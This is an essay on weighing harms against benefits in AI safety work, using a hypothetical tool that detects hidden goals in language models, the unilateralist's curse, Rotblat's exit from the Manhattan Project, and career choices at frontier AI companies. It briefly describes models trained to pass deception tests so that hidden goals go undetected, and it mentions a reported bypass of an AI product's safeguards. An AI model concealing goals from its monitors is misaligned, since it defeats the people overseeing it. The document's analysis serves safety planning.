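|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Don't take the job |
| 1 to 100 | Check whether the work harms people as a means, whether they haven't consented, whether it exploits a group, and whether it is unjust; if any answer is yes, it is probably best to refuse |
| More than 100, with high confidence | The benefits may outweigh these other objections |

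The figure of 100 depends on a person's moral views. People closer to consequentialism might accept 10, while those who put more weight on moral rules might require more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits 2 to 5 times as large as the harm may be enough. 80,000 Hours describes its figures as a rough impression of the philosophical literature. It assumes that the sizes of the benefits and harms are known, so uncertainty calls for more caution.

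80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and donates $50,000 of it to an effective charity. It estimates that each dollar donated does as much good as giving $80 to random Americans, so the donations are worth $4 million a year. It puts the harm from an average finance job at about $70,000 a year, so the good is about 57 times the harm. This is below 100, so the details of the job matter. Selling people mortgages while hiding the risk that they can't repay them involves deception and fails the check, but trading against wealthy investors who understand the market seems to pass.

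80,000 Hours rules out some actions in any job, including fraud, violent protest, and concealing important bad news to make a cause look better. A team that hid the tool's failures from its funders would break the rule against concealment, however good its ratio was.

A ratio can mislead because it depends on how people group the effects. If the tool's team first subtracts the acceleration harm from the benefit, it can report a ratio of (20 − 5) / (4 + 3) ≈ 2.1, which is above the lowest threshold, even though the project hasn't changed. The fairest method is to count every expected harm to others as a harm, even if it arises from the same event as the benefit.

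### The dispute over a tenfold margin

Saunders suggested a similar threshold for decisions that impose serious risks on the public. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits 10 times as large might be, if the decision-makers are confident that their estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten. He also wanted them to examine the benefits as rigorously as the harms and to have independent people check their argument.

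A commenter objected that a tenfold margin would cripple even responsible developers. Suppose a US government project has an 8% chance of causing an AI takeover, while a careless Chinese project has a 50% chance. Replacing the Chinese project with the American one would remove 50 percentage points of risk and add 8, a ratio of about 6. A tenfold margin would therefore forbid the American project, even though it would cut the total risk by 42 points. The commenter added that a crippling rule could still be a good one.

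This example relies on two strong assumptions, that the American project would stop the Chinese one rather than just add to the danger, and that both risk estimates are fair. In the commenter's version, the estimates come from outsiders with access to both projects and no stake in either. People in a real race would rarely have such evidence, and each side would be tempted to exaggerate the other's recklessness. But if the evidence did exist, a rule that chose a 50% risk over an 8% one would be hard to defend.

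Another commenter thought the number mattered less than who had examined the decision and whether a large, varied group without conflicts of interest agreed that it was good for humanity. In reply, a commenter who appears to be Saunders dropped the tenfold margin for percentage points of extinction risk, and suggested requiring something like a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for bias. This commenter remained suspicious of cases where the good and harm only just balance.

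The detection tool fails this test too. Even if the errors in its estimates are independent, it has only about an 82% chance of doing more good than harm. To reach 95%, its estimated net benefit would have to be about 14 instead of 8. However, a 95% rule ignores how bad the other 5% could be. An action with a 95% chance of removing 1 micro-risk and a 5% chance of adding 100 would pass, even though it adds about 4 on average. The rule is therefore useful only as an additional check on a project whose expected benefit is already positive.

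### What this means for the detection tool

The tool's harms are side effects, so the most lenient threshold, 2 to 5, applies. A ratio of 1.7 is below even that range. The people at risk haven't consented, so the team has another reason for caution under the 80,000 Hours procedure.

A consequentialist would reply that the ratio has no moral importance in itself. A project that removes 2 micro-risks and adds 0.02 has a ratio of 100, but its net benefit is less than 2, while the tool's is 8. On this view, the five people should build the tool if the estimates are sound and they have no better use for the year. But a sensible consequentialist would also worry that a low ratio leaves little room for error. After the correction for optimism in the previous section, the net benefit was only 0.5, and a little damage to the team's reputation or to trust in safety research could make it negative.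 80,000 Hours also says that nobody should be certain of consequentialism, and cites a survey in which only about 24% of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards it.

Rights theorists think people have claims against being harmed that a slightly larger benefit to others can't override. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* describes a moderate version of this view, in which killing one person to save three is wrong because the benefit is too small compared with the harm, but killing one to save billions may be permissible. By this standard, most rights theorists would reject the tool in its original form. Some might accept it if it lowered every individual's risk, since nobody would then be sacrificed for anyone else, but they would want better evidence of this than the team's own estimates.

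Both might prefer the version that the team gives only to independent testers. It has a slightly higher net benefit and a better ratio, 16 / 7 ≈ 2.3. That just clears the lowest threshold, but the ratio falls to 1.1 if the benefit is half as large. The rights theorist would still ask who authorised five people to decide who may use the tool. The team could answer better if an independent body chose the testers.

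## Checking your judgment, setting conditions and stopping

Every figure for the detection tool came from the five people who want to build it. They may be honest and careful, but they also thought of the tool, liked the idea and gave up other work for it. Anyone who expected it to do more harm than good would not have joined, so nobody with that view helps to estimate the harms. Whole fields can develop the same problem, because researchers who decide a line of work is dangerous tend to leave it, and those who stay review each other's plans.

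In many occupations, experience corrects such errors. A cook who oversalts the soup hears about it the same evening. But nobody can observe a rise of 12 in a million in the chance of catastrophe, so a safety team could do harm for years without finding out. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* lists weak feedback, a lack of expert consensus and sensitive information among the conditions in which well-meaning people are most likely to do harm. It suggests that AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest field 80,000 Hours recommends.

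### Motivated reasoning and groupthink

Motivated reasoning means looking for arguments that support a conclusion one already wants. In *Project Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an AI safety researcher worries that motivated reasoning has shaped the field's attitude to its side effects. Most safety researchers seemed to agree that they needn't worry much about advancing capabilities, mainly because someone else would probably make the same advance within six months. The researcher mostly agreed, because whenever they had held back from an ambitious capabilities project, somebody else had soon done it.

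But as far as the researcher knew, nobody had studied the question systematically. People who want to continue their research might do so even if they saw a compelling case against it. They could also fall into groupthink, each reassured because nobody else seems worried. The post proposes that one to four people spend up to two years on the question, if a first look suggests they can make progress. They would write guidelines on when a side effect should change how researchers publish a project or whether they do it at all.

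The six-month argument shows why such a study would be useful. Researchers will notice when somebody else publishes an idea they dropped, but nothing similar reminds them of the dropped ideas that nobody pursued. If they rely on memory alone, they will therefore overestimate how replaceable people are.

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that claims that capabilities work is necessary for alignment should meet a higher standard, because there are few alignment researchers and they have little time to find and spread counter-arguments. This seems fair, since a project's supporters earn their living from it and some own shares in the company that would profit, while usually nobody earns anything by arguing against it. A funder could correct part of the imbalance by paying a critic for a few weeks' work.

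### The unilateralist's curse

Even unbiased people can make bad decisions as a group. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any one of several people can start a project without the others' consent. They all want what is best for everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of the project's value. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic person thinks it is good, even if no one else does, so the decision depends on the highest estimate instead of the average.

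Suppose a project's true value is −1, which means that it does harm. Five people assess it independently, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An assessor will think the project is good only if their error is greater than +1. The chances are

one given assessor: 1 − 0.84 = 0.16

at least one of five: 1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 0.58

Even though each assessor is right 84% of the time, the harmful project will probably go ahead, because it takes only one mistaken assessor to start it. With ten assessors, the chance that it goes ahead rises to 82%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one to start a plague.

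For the detection tool, the relevant assessors are all the groups that could build it. If four groups have considered building such a tool and decided against it, a fifth group's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the tool is a good idea.

The most obvious remedy is for the assessors to share their estimates. If all five do so and act on the average, the typical error falls to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and they wrongly go ahead only about 1% of the time. But they may not know who the others are, and in some cases sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.

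An assessor who can't consult the others can require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher, assuming that the true values of projects are centred on zero and vary about as much as the assessors' errors. With four assessors, each should act only if their own estimate is above about 1. For a project whose true value is −1, this lowers the chance that somebody goes ahead from about 50% to 9%.

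*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains why a higher bar makes sense. My decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, so I should ask what their inaction tells me. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and each of five assessors is right 75% of the time. If I like a project but the other four studied it and rejected it, the chance that it is good is only

1 / (1 + 3³) ≈ 3.6%

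This reasoning applies only if the others judged the project bad. They may never have thought of it, which is common in a small field, or they may have liked it and held back because they were reasoning the same way about me.

Assessors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote, or an imagined vote if a real one is impossible. They note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, because tall people are presumably no more optimistic than short ones. Biologists decided as a group in 1974, when many of them agreed to stop research combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They resumed it under shared guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

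### When one person can block good work

The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes, because one person's mistake can block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay. If a project's true value is +1 and each of five reviewers can veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly do so.

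The following figures apply their model to four ways of deciding, again with five independent assessors.

| Decision rule | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can go ahead alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Two objections stop the project | 0.3% | 18% |
| One objection stops the project | 0.01% | 58% |

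A majority vote makes the fewest errors in total, but a stricter rule may be better if a bad project would do much more harm than a good one would do good. 80,000 Hours recommends not going ahead if a significant minority of informed people still expect serious harm after discussing the project. This is similar to stopping a project after two objections, but it should block fewer good projects because the objectors have to expect serious harm. It also matters whether critics think the project is harmful or merely useless. If they think it's useless and haven't studied it much, that is little reason to stop.

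### When deferring to a group fails

These figures assume that the assessors make independent errors. If all five rely on the same mistaken report, the chance that somebody starts the harmful project falls from 58% to 16%, but the chance that a majority vote is wrong rises from 3% to 16%. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. The guru's view wins every vote, even if the other 10% follow many different teachers and all agree that the guru is wrong. Their agreement may be better evidence than the majority's.

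A vote can also include the wrong people. Those able to build a risky technology are partly self-selected, because people who thought it was a bad idea never acquired the skills. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a vote among those able to act leaves out the millions who may be affected.

The post's main objection is that some people in history did good by defying those around them. Its examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The post also argues that loyalty, punishment and the fear of standing out already discourage independent action. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might not have improved history overall, but reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember and that pressure to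 conform is probably weaker in science now than it was before the Enlightenment.

The objection is strong for whistleblowing, where the people with access often have something to hide. It is weaker for the detection tool, because the other people who could build it mostly share the team's aims and have no obvious reason to suppress it. The best compromise, from another comment on the same post, is to think independently but act together. Team members then need to feel free to disagree, or their votes will show little of what they actually think.

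### A review before the decision

The detection tool's team could spend two or three weeks on a review before it commits to a year of work. It should write the case against the project first, while its members are still free to change their minds. The strongest case is probably that developers will train their models until the tool finds nothing, so that a model with hidden goals passes every test and people trust it more. If a critic reads the team's case and says it misses what worries them, the case needs more work.

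The next step is to ask informed opponents. For this tool, they might include a researcher who opposes publishing such methods, an engineer who would receive the test results, and a lawyer who works on government surveillance. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely would also be useful, since the tool does more harm than good if the risk is below about 4.7%. Each should give their own estimates before seeing the team's. 80,000 Hours advises giving more weight to people with a record of good judgment on similar questions than to people with impressive titles.

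The team and its critics should then write down forecasts about events they will be able to observe. For example:

| Event within a year of release | Team | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| At least three large developers test every new model with the tool | 70% | 30% |
| A developer trains a model against the tool | 10% | 50% |
| Somebody adapts the tool to remove a model's refusals | 15% | 20% |

Such forecasts provide some of the feedback that the field lacks. The critic gave five times the probability that the team did to a developer training a model against the tool. If that happens, the team should put more trust in the critic's other estimates. The team and the critic nearly agree on the last forecast, so its outcome would teach them almost nothing.

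Finally, the team should name a finding that would change its decision. Suppose it estimated a benefit of 20 micro-risks by assuming that five developers would hold back a model after a bad result, and that each contributes 4. With three such developers, the benefit is 12 and the project breaks even. If the team asks the developers and finds only two who would hold back a model, it should not build the tool in its original form. It needs to set the minimum at three before asking, or it may be tempted to decide that two is enough.

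Some projects need less checking than this. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan think a first research project is very unlikely to do a lot of harm, especially if the researcher has no mentor. A newcomer who is seriously worried can ask one experienced person.

### Changing the project instead of dropping it

If a review shows that most of the harm comes from one part of the project, the team can ask whether it needs that part. Suppose a testing tool reports whether a model seems to have a hidden goal, and also shows which parts of the model produce that goal. The testers need only the report, so the team could leave out the second function, which criminals would want to adapt.

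Researchers can also choose how widely to share their work. Hobbhahn and Chan describe a series of steps: sending a document to a few trusted people, posting on a specialist forum, releasing a public preprint, and publishing at a major conference. They recommend starting with the small circle if the work could greatly advance capabilities, and publishing widely if it couldn't. Most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small group of researchers, while most readers of a conference paper care more about capabilities.

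Hobbhahn and Chan also give good reasons to publish. Other researchers can find mistakes and build on the work, newcomers can learn from it, and teams check their results more carefully when they know strangers will read them. When they wrote, interpretability had contributed little to capabilities. But they warn against relying on this record, because a few results probably have most of the impact, so several harmless minor papers don't show that a major one will be harmless.

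Hobbhahn and Chan also worry that developers will train models to pass published tests for deception, so they want to keep some tests in reserve. The detection tool's team could publish its general method and its error rates but keep half of the tests secret. Outsiders then couldn't check the whole tool themselves, so the team should give the secret tests to at least two independent groups and have them report how well the tests work.

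Some of the researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought publication was the wrong thing to focus on. Neel Nanda argued that research that would do harm if published is mostly not worth doing, and that secrecy and excessive worry could hold back a field that is very important for alignment. Stephen Casper agreed that it may often be better to avoid work that is too risky to publish, and added that anyone who does such work should have no financial stake in the result. Their advice is sensible for someone who can still choose among many topics, but it is less useful if the safest version of a project achieves most of what the open version would, as may be true of the detection tool.

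A delay can help if someone uses the time. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack roughly a month before publishing it. A month's delay would do little for the tool, though, unless developers were preparing new tests or safeguards.

Vetted access is a more lasting restriction. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a working example. The company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but security professionals can apply for one of three levels of less restricted access, depending on their work. The tool's team could similarly let testers run the tool, show developers only their own models' results, and let outside auditors inspect the code.

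The choice of partners can affect how much good and harm a project does. A funder that owns the tests might demand the right to train on them, so the team should settle ownership before accepting any money. It should also prefer testers who don't depend on the developers for most of their income.

### The redesigned tool

Giving the tool only to independent testers cut its benefit from 20 to 16, because some developers' models went untested. If the team persuades those developers to submit every new model to the testers before release, the benefit returns to 20.

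| | Open release | Restricted, some models untested | Restricted, all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Acceleration | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Misuse | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Concentration of power | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total harm | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Net benefit | +8 | +9 | +13 |
| Benefit divided by harm | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Net if the benefit is halved | −2 | +1 | +3 |

The redesign matters most for people who doubt the team's estimates or give extra weight to doing harm. The project now does more good than harm even if the benefit is only half as large as the team thinks. Counting harm done as twice as bad as harm prevented now gives 20 − 14 = +6, compared with −4 for the open release. The estimated benefit is 2.9 times the harm, which is within the most lenient range that 80,000 Hours suggests, though the ratio falls to 1.4 if the benefit is halved. If the errors in the estimates are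 as large as before and independent, the chance that the project does more good than harm rises from 82% to about 93%, still slightly below the 95% that one commenter wanted.

The same five people made these new estimates, so the reductions need checking too. Restrictions can fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a tester leaks the code, which would return acceleration and misuse to 5 and 4. Their expected total would rise from 3 to 4.2, and the net benefit would fall from 13 to 11.8. The redesign would still be worthwhile with a moderate risk of leaks, but the team should ask a security expert whether 20% is realistic.

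### Why the power figure rose

Restricting the tool reduces one risk of concentrated power but creates another. The original 3 micro-risks from a head of state planning a coup might fall to 2, because that leader would have to pressure a tester instead of downloading the code. But whoever chooses the testers can influence which companies may release models. A government that controlled the choice of testers could approve its own systems and hold up a rival's. If this adds 2 micro-risks, the total rises from 3 to 4.

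A government can take control of a company's list of approved users, as the US government did in 2026 during a public dispute with Anthropic. As a safety measure, Anthropic had first offered its Mythos model to a group of organisations that it chose. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that in June the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos or its public version, Fable 5, after Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models because it found the rule too complicated to follow. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary later let the company restore Mythos 5 to trusted defenders, while Fable 5 stayed under restriction.

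People left off such a list can lose protection. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) reports that no Indian organisations had access at first. India's software industry association reportedly complained that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* treats the restricted release as sensible but points out that there are no agreed rules for deciding whom a company should trust.

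The Stimson Center thinks that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, but that such restrictions soon stop doing much good, since open models may catch up within a year. Likewise, if someone else publishes a similar detection tool, restricting the team's own tool will no longer prevent much misuse, but the testers will still have their power. The team should therefore set a date on which the restrictions end unless an independent body renews them.

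### Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project

A project worth starting may later stop being worth continuing. Some people see this as a reason to start when in doubt, because they think a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful* replies that stopping is often harder once people earn their living from the work, especially if outsiders can't judge its value.

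The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best-known example of someone who stopped. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After Germany invaded Poland, his home country, he proposed a study of the bomb to his superior in Liverpool, James Chadwick. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse, since other physicists probably had the same idea and may also have kept quiet. Rotblat explains why he went ahead in a passage of his memoir quoted in *Leaving Manhatten project* (2005). He says that Britain needed the bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and that he never imagined using it even against the Germans.

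Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, at Los Alamos in early 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that in March the project's director, General Leslie Groves, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

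Rotblat wrote that the most common reason his colleagues stayed was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought that these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

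Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat was partly pushed out of the Manhattan Project. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and a diplomatic quarrel over French scientists gave Chadwick a reason to remove anyone who wasn't British from his team. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also finds that some of Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with his account. His explanation of his own motives is therefore uncertain, and his explanation of his colleagues' motives is even more so, but most of them clearly continued after the German threat had gone.

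Rotblat stayed on the Manhattan Project for months after he began to doubt his reason for being there. In an interview for the National Security Archive, he said he had seen from the beginning that the Germans were unlikely to succeed, because the work took an enormous effort even with American resources. He continued because he couldn't be sure that they wouldn't find a shortcut. If people have to be certain before they stop, they can justify continuing almost any project. He could have decided in advance to leave if he thought the chance of a German bomb had fallen below, say, 5%, and reconsidered that chance every month.

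He also depended on his employers for the evidence. A historian who commented on Wellerstein's article says Groves tried to limit the news about Germany so that the scientists would keep working. Rotblat couldn't easily warn the other scientists. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books from a writer who had corresponded with him, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues why he was leaving.

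In *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, Lizka suggests that Rotblat found it easier to leave Los Alamos because, unlike most of his colleagues, he had worked out his reasons before joining. He was also less absorbed in life there, where secrecy, urgency and admiration for the leaders discouraged doubt. Lizka recommends that people joining a project write down their reasons, the events that would definitely make them leave, and the warning signs that would make them seriously consider it, then share the list with someone they trust. This seems worth an afternoon for anybody joining a project that may also do harm. It may not be enough, since Rotblat wrote 40 years later that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

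### Stopping rules for the detection tool

A good stopping rule names something people can observe, a date or threshold, and what happens next. The team might adopt these rules before it starts:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| After three months, fewer than two developers have agreed in writing to hold back a model that fails | Stop before building the full tool |
| The tool misses more than half of the hidden goals that outsiders plant in test models | Release nothing |
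| A developer trains a model against the tool | Withdraw the tool from that developer and switch to the reserve tests; end the project if a second developer does it |
| A government or funder starts choosing the testers | Suspend access until an independent body takes over |
| Twelve months have passed | End the project unless outside reviewers vote to renew it |

The first two rules apply before anyone outside the project has the tool, when stopping still prevents nearly all the harm. The threshold is two developers because, at 4 micro-risks each, they provide a benefit of 8, just above the redesigned project's harms of 7. The last rule shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue.

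Someone outside the team should hold a copy of the rules and receive the evidence directly. If the team later finds a new reason to continue, as the scientists at Los Alamos did when the war with Japan replaced the race with Germany as their reason, it should treat the work as a new project and repeat the review. The new reason may be good, but the team didn't weigh it when accepting the risks.

Stopping rules that are too sensitive would cause the same problem as giving every reviewer a veto. A false rumour that a developer had trained against the tool could end a useful project. The team can reduce this danger by pausing for a fixed period, such as 30 days, while an outsider checks the evidence.

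Individual members need their own rules, because a person can leave even if the project continues. Rotblat's departure ended his part in making the bomb, though it did not stop the work. Before joining, each member should make sure they can afford several months without pay and that their contract lets them tell colleagues why they are leaving.

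## Applying the method to a job at a frontier AI company

The five people building the detection tool could redesign it, choose who received it and set a date to end it. Someone who joins a frontier AI company has no such control over its main product, but they can choose the employer, the role and some of the terms. People who worry about AI have argued about that choice for years.

The most detailed career advice on this question is probably *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* by the charity 80,000 Hours (2023, substantially updated in August 2024). Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It says that such a job is the best option for some readers, and that other jobs at the same companies may be extremely harmful. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, so readers may want to compare its advice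 with that of people who have no such ties.

### What each kind of role produces

The first step, as with any project, is to write down what the work will produce and who will use it. The answers differ so much between roles that a single verdict on "working at an AI company" is not very useful.

| Role | What it may prevent | How it may add to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The release of a model with faults nobody noticed | Makes products more useful, and the company more trusted |
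| Security | Theft of a model by criminals or a foreign state | Helps one company keep exclusive control of a strong model |
| Policy | Bad laws, or none | Lets a company shape the rules for itself and its rivals |
| Capabilities | A less careful company taking the lead | Brings powerful AI forward |
| Commercial (sales, fundraising, communications) | The same | Pays for larger training runs, and may add to hype |

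Security roles are the easiest to judge. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft is good however responsible the company is, while the value of communications work depends on how responsible it is. Safety researchers inside a company can use stronger models, more computing power and more information than outsiders. Their work may also speed up AI, but 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still lowers the total risk, though it acknowledges that people disagree about which research has done so. Policy staff have a conflict of interest because they help write rules for their own employer.

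80,000 Hours advises people not to take capabilities or commercial roles unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them succeed. It thinks training ever larger models is the fastest route to dangerous AI, followed by better designs and better data. It expects work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or building applications, to speed up dangerous AI less. That distinction is less useful now that AI agents do much of the research, because improving a finished model can also speed up work on the next one.

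The harm and the good a person would do by taking the job both depend on what would happen if they turned it down. 80,000 Hours does not accept the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, partly because frontier AI companies select for skill and seem short of talent. To judge the good they would do, a safety researcher should compare the job with similar work at a government institute, a university or an independent tester such as METR. There are many more such places than there used to be, although few can offer the same access to the strongest models.

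### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years studying AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, including the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He published his reasons for moving, which are useful because he shares many of the beliefs of the company's critics.

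Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic itself could cause that outcome. In his view, no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to try, and that the medical and economic benefits don't justify the danger at present. The only good reason he sees for trying is that someone else may build it anyway.

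He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He also expected to learn how frontier development works, after years of writing about it from a distance. He raises an important objection to his own plan, which is that an AI that takes over the world will probably be one that ignores its instructions, so better instructions will not help. Writing "do not take over the world" is much easier than building a system that obeys. He gives this argument some weight but still thinks the work is worth trying.

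He also believes that Anthropic as a whole does more good than harm in expectation. Frontier companies can do things that few others can, such as studying the strongest models, showing the public evidence of danger and setting an example of careful testing, and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals. He thinks this outweighs what Anthropic adds to the AI race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he points out that the comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is less sure of this judgment than he would like, and he is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

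Carlsmith does not treat the company's overall effect as decisive. By default, he thinks, an extra worker strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a particular job can push the other way. In the terms used for the detection tool:

added risk = share of the company's overall effect + harm the role itself enables − risk the role removes

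Suppose a company adds 1,000 micro-risks a year and each of its 5,000 employees contributes equally. Each employee's default share is then 0.2 micro-risks. A safety researcher whose findings remove 1 micro-risk lowers the total by 0.8, even though the company is harmful. But if the same findings lead the company to release models sooner, and this adds 1.5, the researcher raises the total by 0.7. These numbers are invented, and all three terms should be measured against what the next candidate would do.

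Carlsmith seems right that a good job can exist inside a bad company. His evidence that such jobs are common is weaker, since it is mainly his intuition about people he knows, including the Anthropic safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez. Most arguments against him are about the middle term in the formula.

### The case for always saying no

Several software engineers have asked one critic about jobs at these companies, and the critic always tells them not to take one. The critic thinks the companies mainly produce research that hastens the arrival of superhuman machines, and that none of them is on track to make those machines safe. Refusing to work on capabilities doesn't solve the problem, the critic argues, because most of the companies' safety work either helps them build stronger models or gives them an excuse to do so.

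The critic goes through five arguments for taking a job anyway:

- **Safety discoveries.** The critic gives Anthropic and Google DeepMind credit for landmark research, but thinks it is too little and too late. One more researcher will not change that, and a contract may prevent the researcher from taking a discovery elsewhere.
- **Warning the public.** Companies will probably show their most alarming results only to senior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. There may never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so people may wait too long.
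- **Changing the company.** A newcomer would need to gain influence, avoid being won over, push against the company's financial interests and survive the reaction. Many safety-minded people at OpenAI tried this and left.
- **Experience.** The hiring standard is so high that anyone who gets a research job could already do good work elsewhere, and these companies offer little mentoring.
- **Replacing someone worse.** This argument assumes that the newcomer won't be much better at advancing capabilities than the next candidate, will be much better at improving safety, and has nothing more useful to do outside.

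The critic recommends working on policy or at independent research groups instead, partly because many officials are more worried than they admit in public.

The critic's points about experience and changing the company are persuasive, and 80,000 Hours agrees that the hope of influencing a company's culture should not be a main reason for joining. But the word "always" is hard to defend. The critic does not discuss security, where the benefit doesn't depend on anyone solving alignment. The critic also accepts that AI companies produced some of the best alignment research, so the argument depends on how much that research also helped them build stronger models. The critic gives reasons to think it helped a lot but doesn't estimate how much.

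### Does safety research make these companies more dangerous?

Another critic argues that technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic does harm on average. The first reason is that the task may be hopeless, because safety researchers are looking for a general way to contain systems that other engineers keep making more complex and connecting to more of the outside world. In other industries, people make a machine safe by first deciding what it is for, who will use it and where, but AI companies want to sell one system to everybody for everything. This critic would welcome employees who tried to narrow the uses of these systems, but doubts that their managers would let them.

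The critic also points out that safety work can improve products and capabilities. Competition can change a person's work after they join, because managers can reassign them. Finally, a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians.

A commenter replied that even a researcher with no real power may do some good. They would know what the company is doing and could use that knowledge later in their career. Capabilities researchers might take the danger more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried about it. If the company did something reckless, an insider could report it, or at least leave a written record of objections. The company's internal politics might also change.

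The critic said the main question was whether employees would speak out about bad practices. If they did, having safety researchers inside might be good after all, but if they only talked to colleagues and waited, they might never act. The critic also warned against waiting for clear proof of a risk of extinction, which might come too late, and suggested that employees report more ordinary wrongs now, such as the misuse of copyrighted work.

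Part of this dispute was about 80,000 Hours, which advertises jobs at AI companies. The critic complained that people could go straight from a listing to an application without seeing any warning. One 80,000 Hours staff member replied that technical safety research at these companies was not harmful on balance, and that for some readers even a job outside safety could be the best next step. Another said the links to its warnings had disappeared by accident, restored the links, and removed one job that no longer met its standard.

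The critic also argues that individual decisions may be the wrong thing to look at. If the whole AI safety community stopped recommending these companies, the public would see that the community disapproves of the race, which no single refusal can show. The critic would even prefer the companies to hire less talented people with worse reputations. This makes some sense for roles that attract customers or other recruits, but much less for security, where a worse engineer makes theft more likely. A boycott would also tend to remove the most worried employees first, which might make the companies more reckless. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. A person who refuses a job for this reason should still say so publicly, because the public won't learn anything from a private refusal.

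### Can an employee rely on Anthropic's promises?

80,000 Hours advises applicants to judge a company by actions that require sacrifice rather than by its statements. It adds that current employees are mostly honest but work there because they already believe in the company's decisions. Anthropic is the hardest case because it is the only frontier company that many people concerned about AI risk would consider joining. A critique of its leaders argues that the company has become an ordinary competitor in the AI race and that employees should treat it as one.

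Some of the charges concern written policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models improve. In October 2023 it included a commitment to plan the company's finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Later versions dropped this commitment, and according to the critique the company did not announce the change. In May 2025, a week before releasing a model that required stronger security, Anthropic narrowed the requirement so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it can't control their risks.

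Other charges rest on private conversations. Two early investors reportedly got the impression that Anthropic would not release models that advanced the frontier. In March 2024 it released a model that it said did so. Some employees later said that avoiding this had been a priority at the time but never an explicit promise. Both sides may be sincere, but the critic thinks that a company raising large sums to build something so dangerous should not leave investors with such a false impression.

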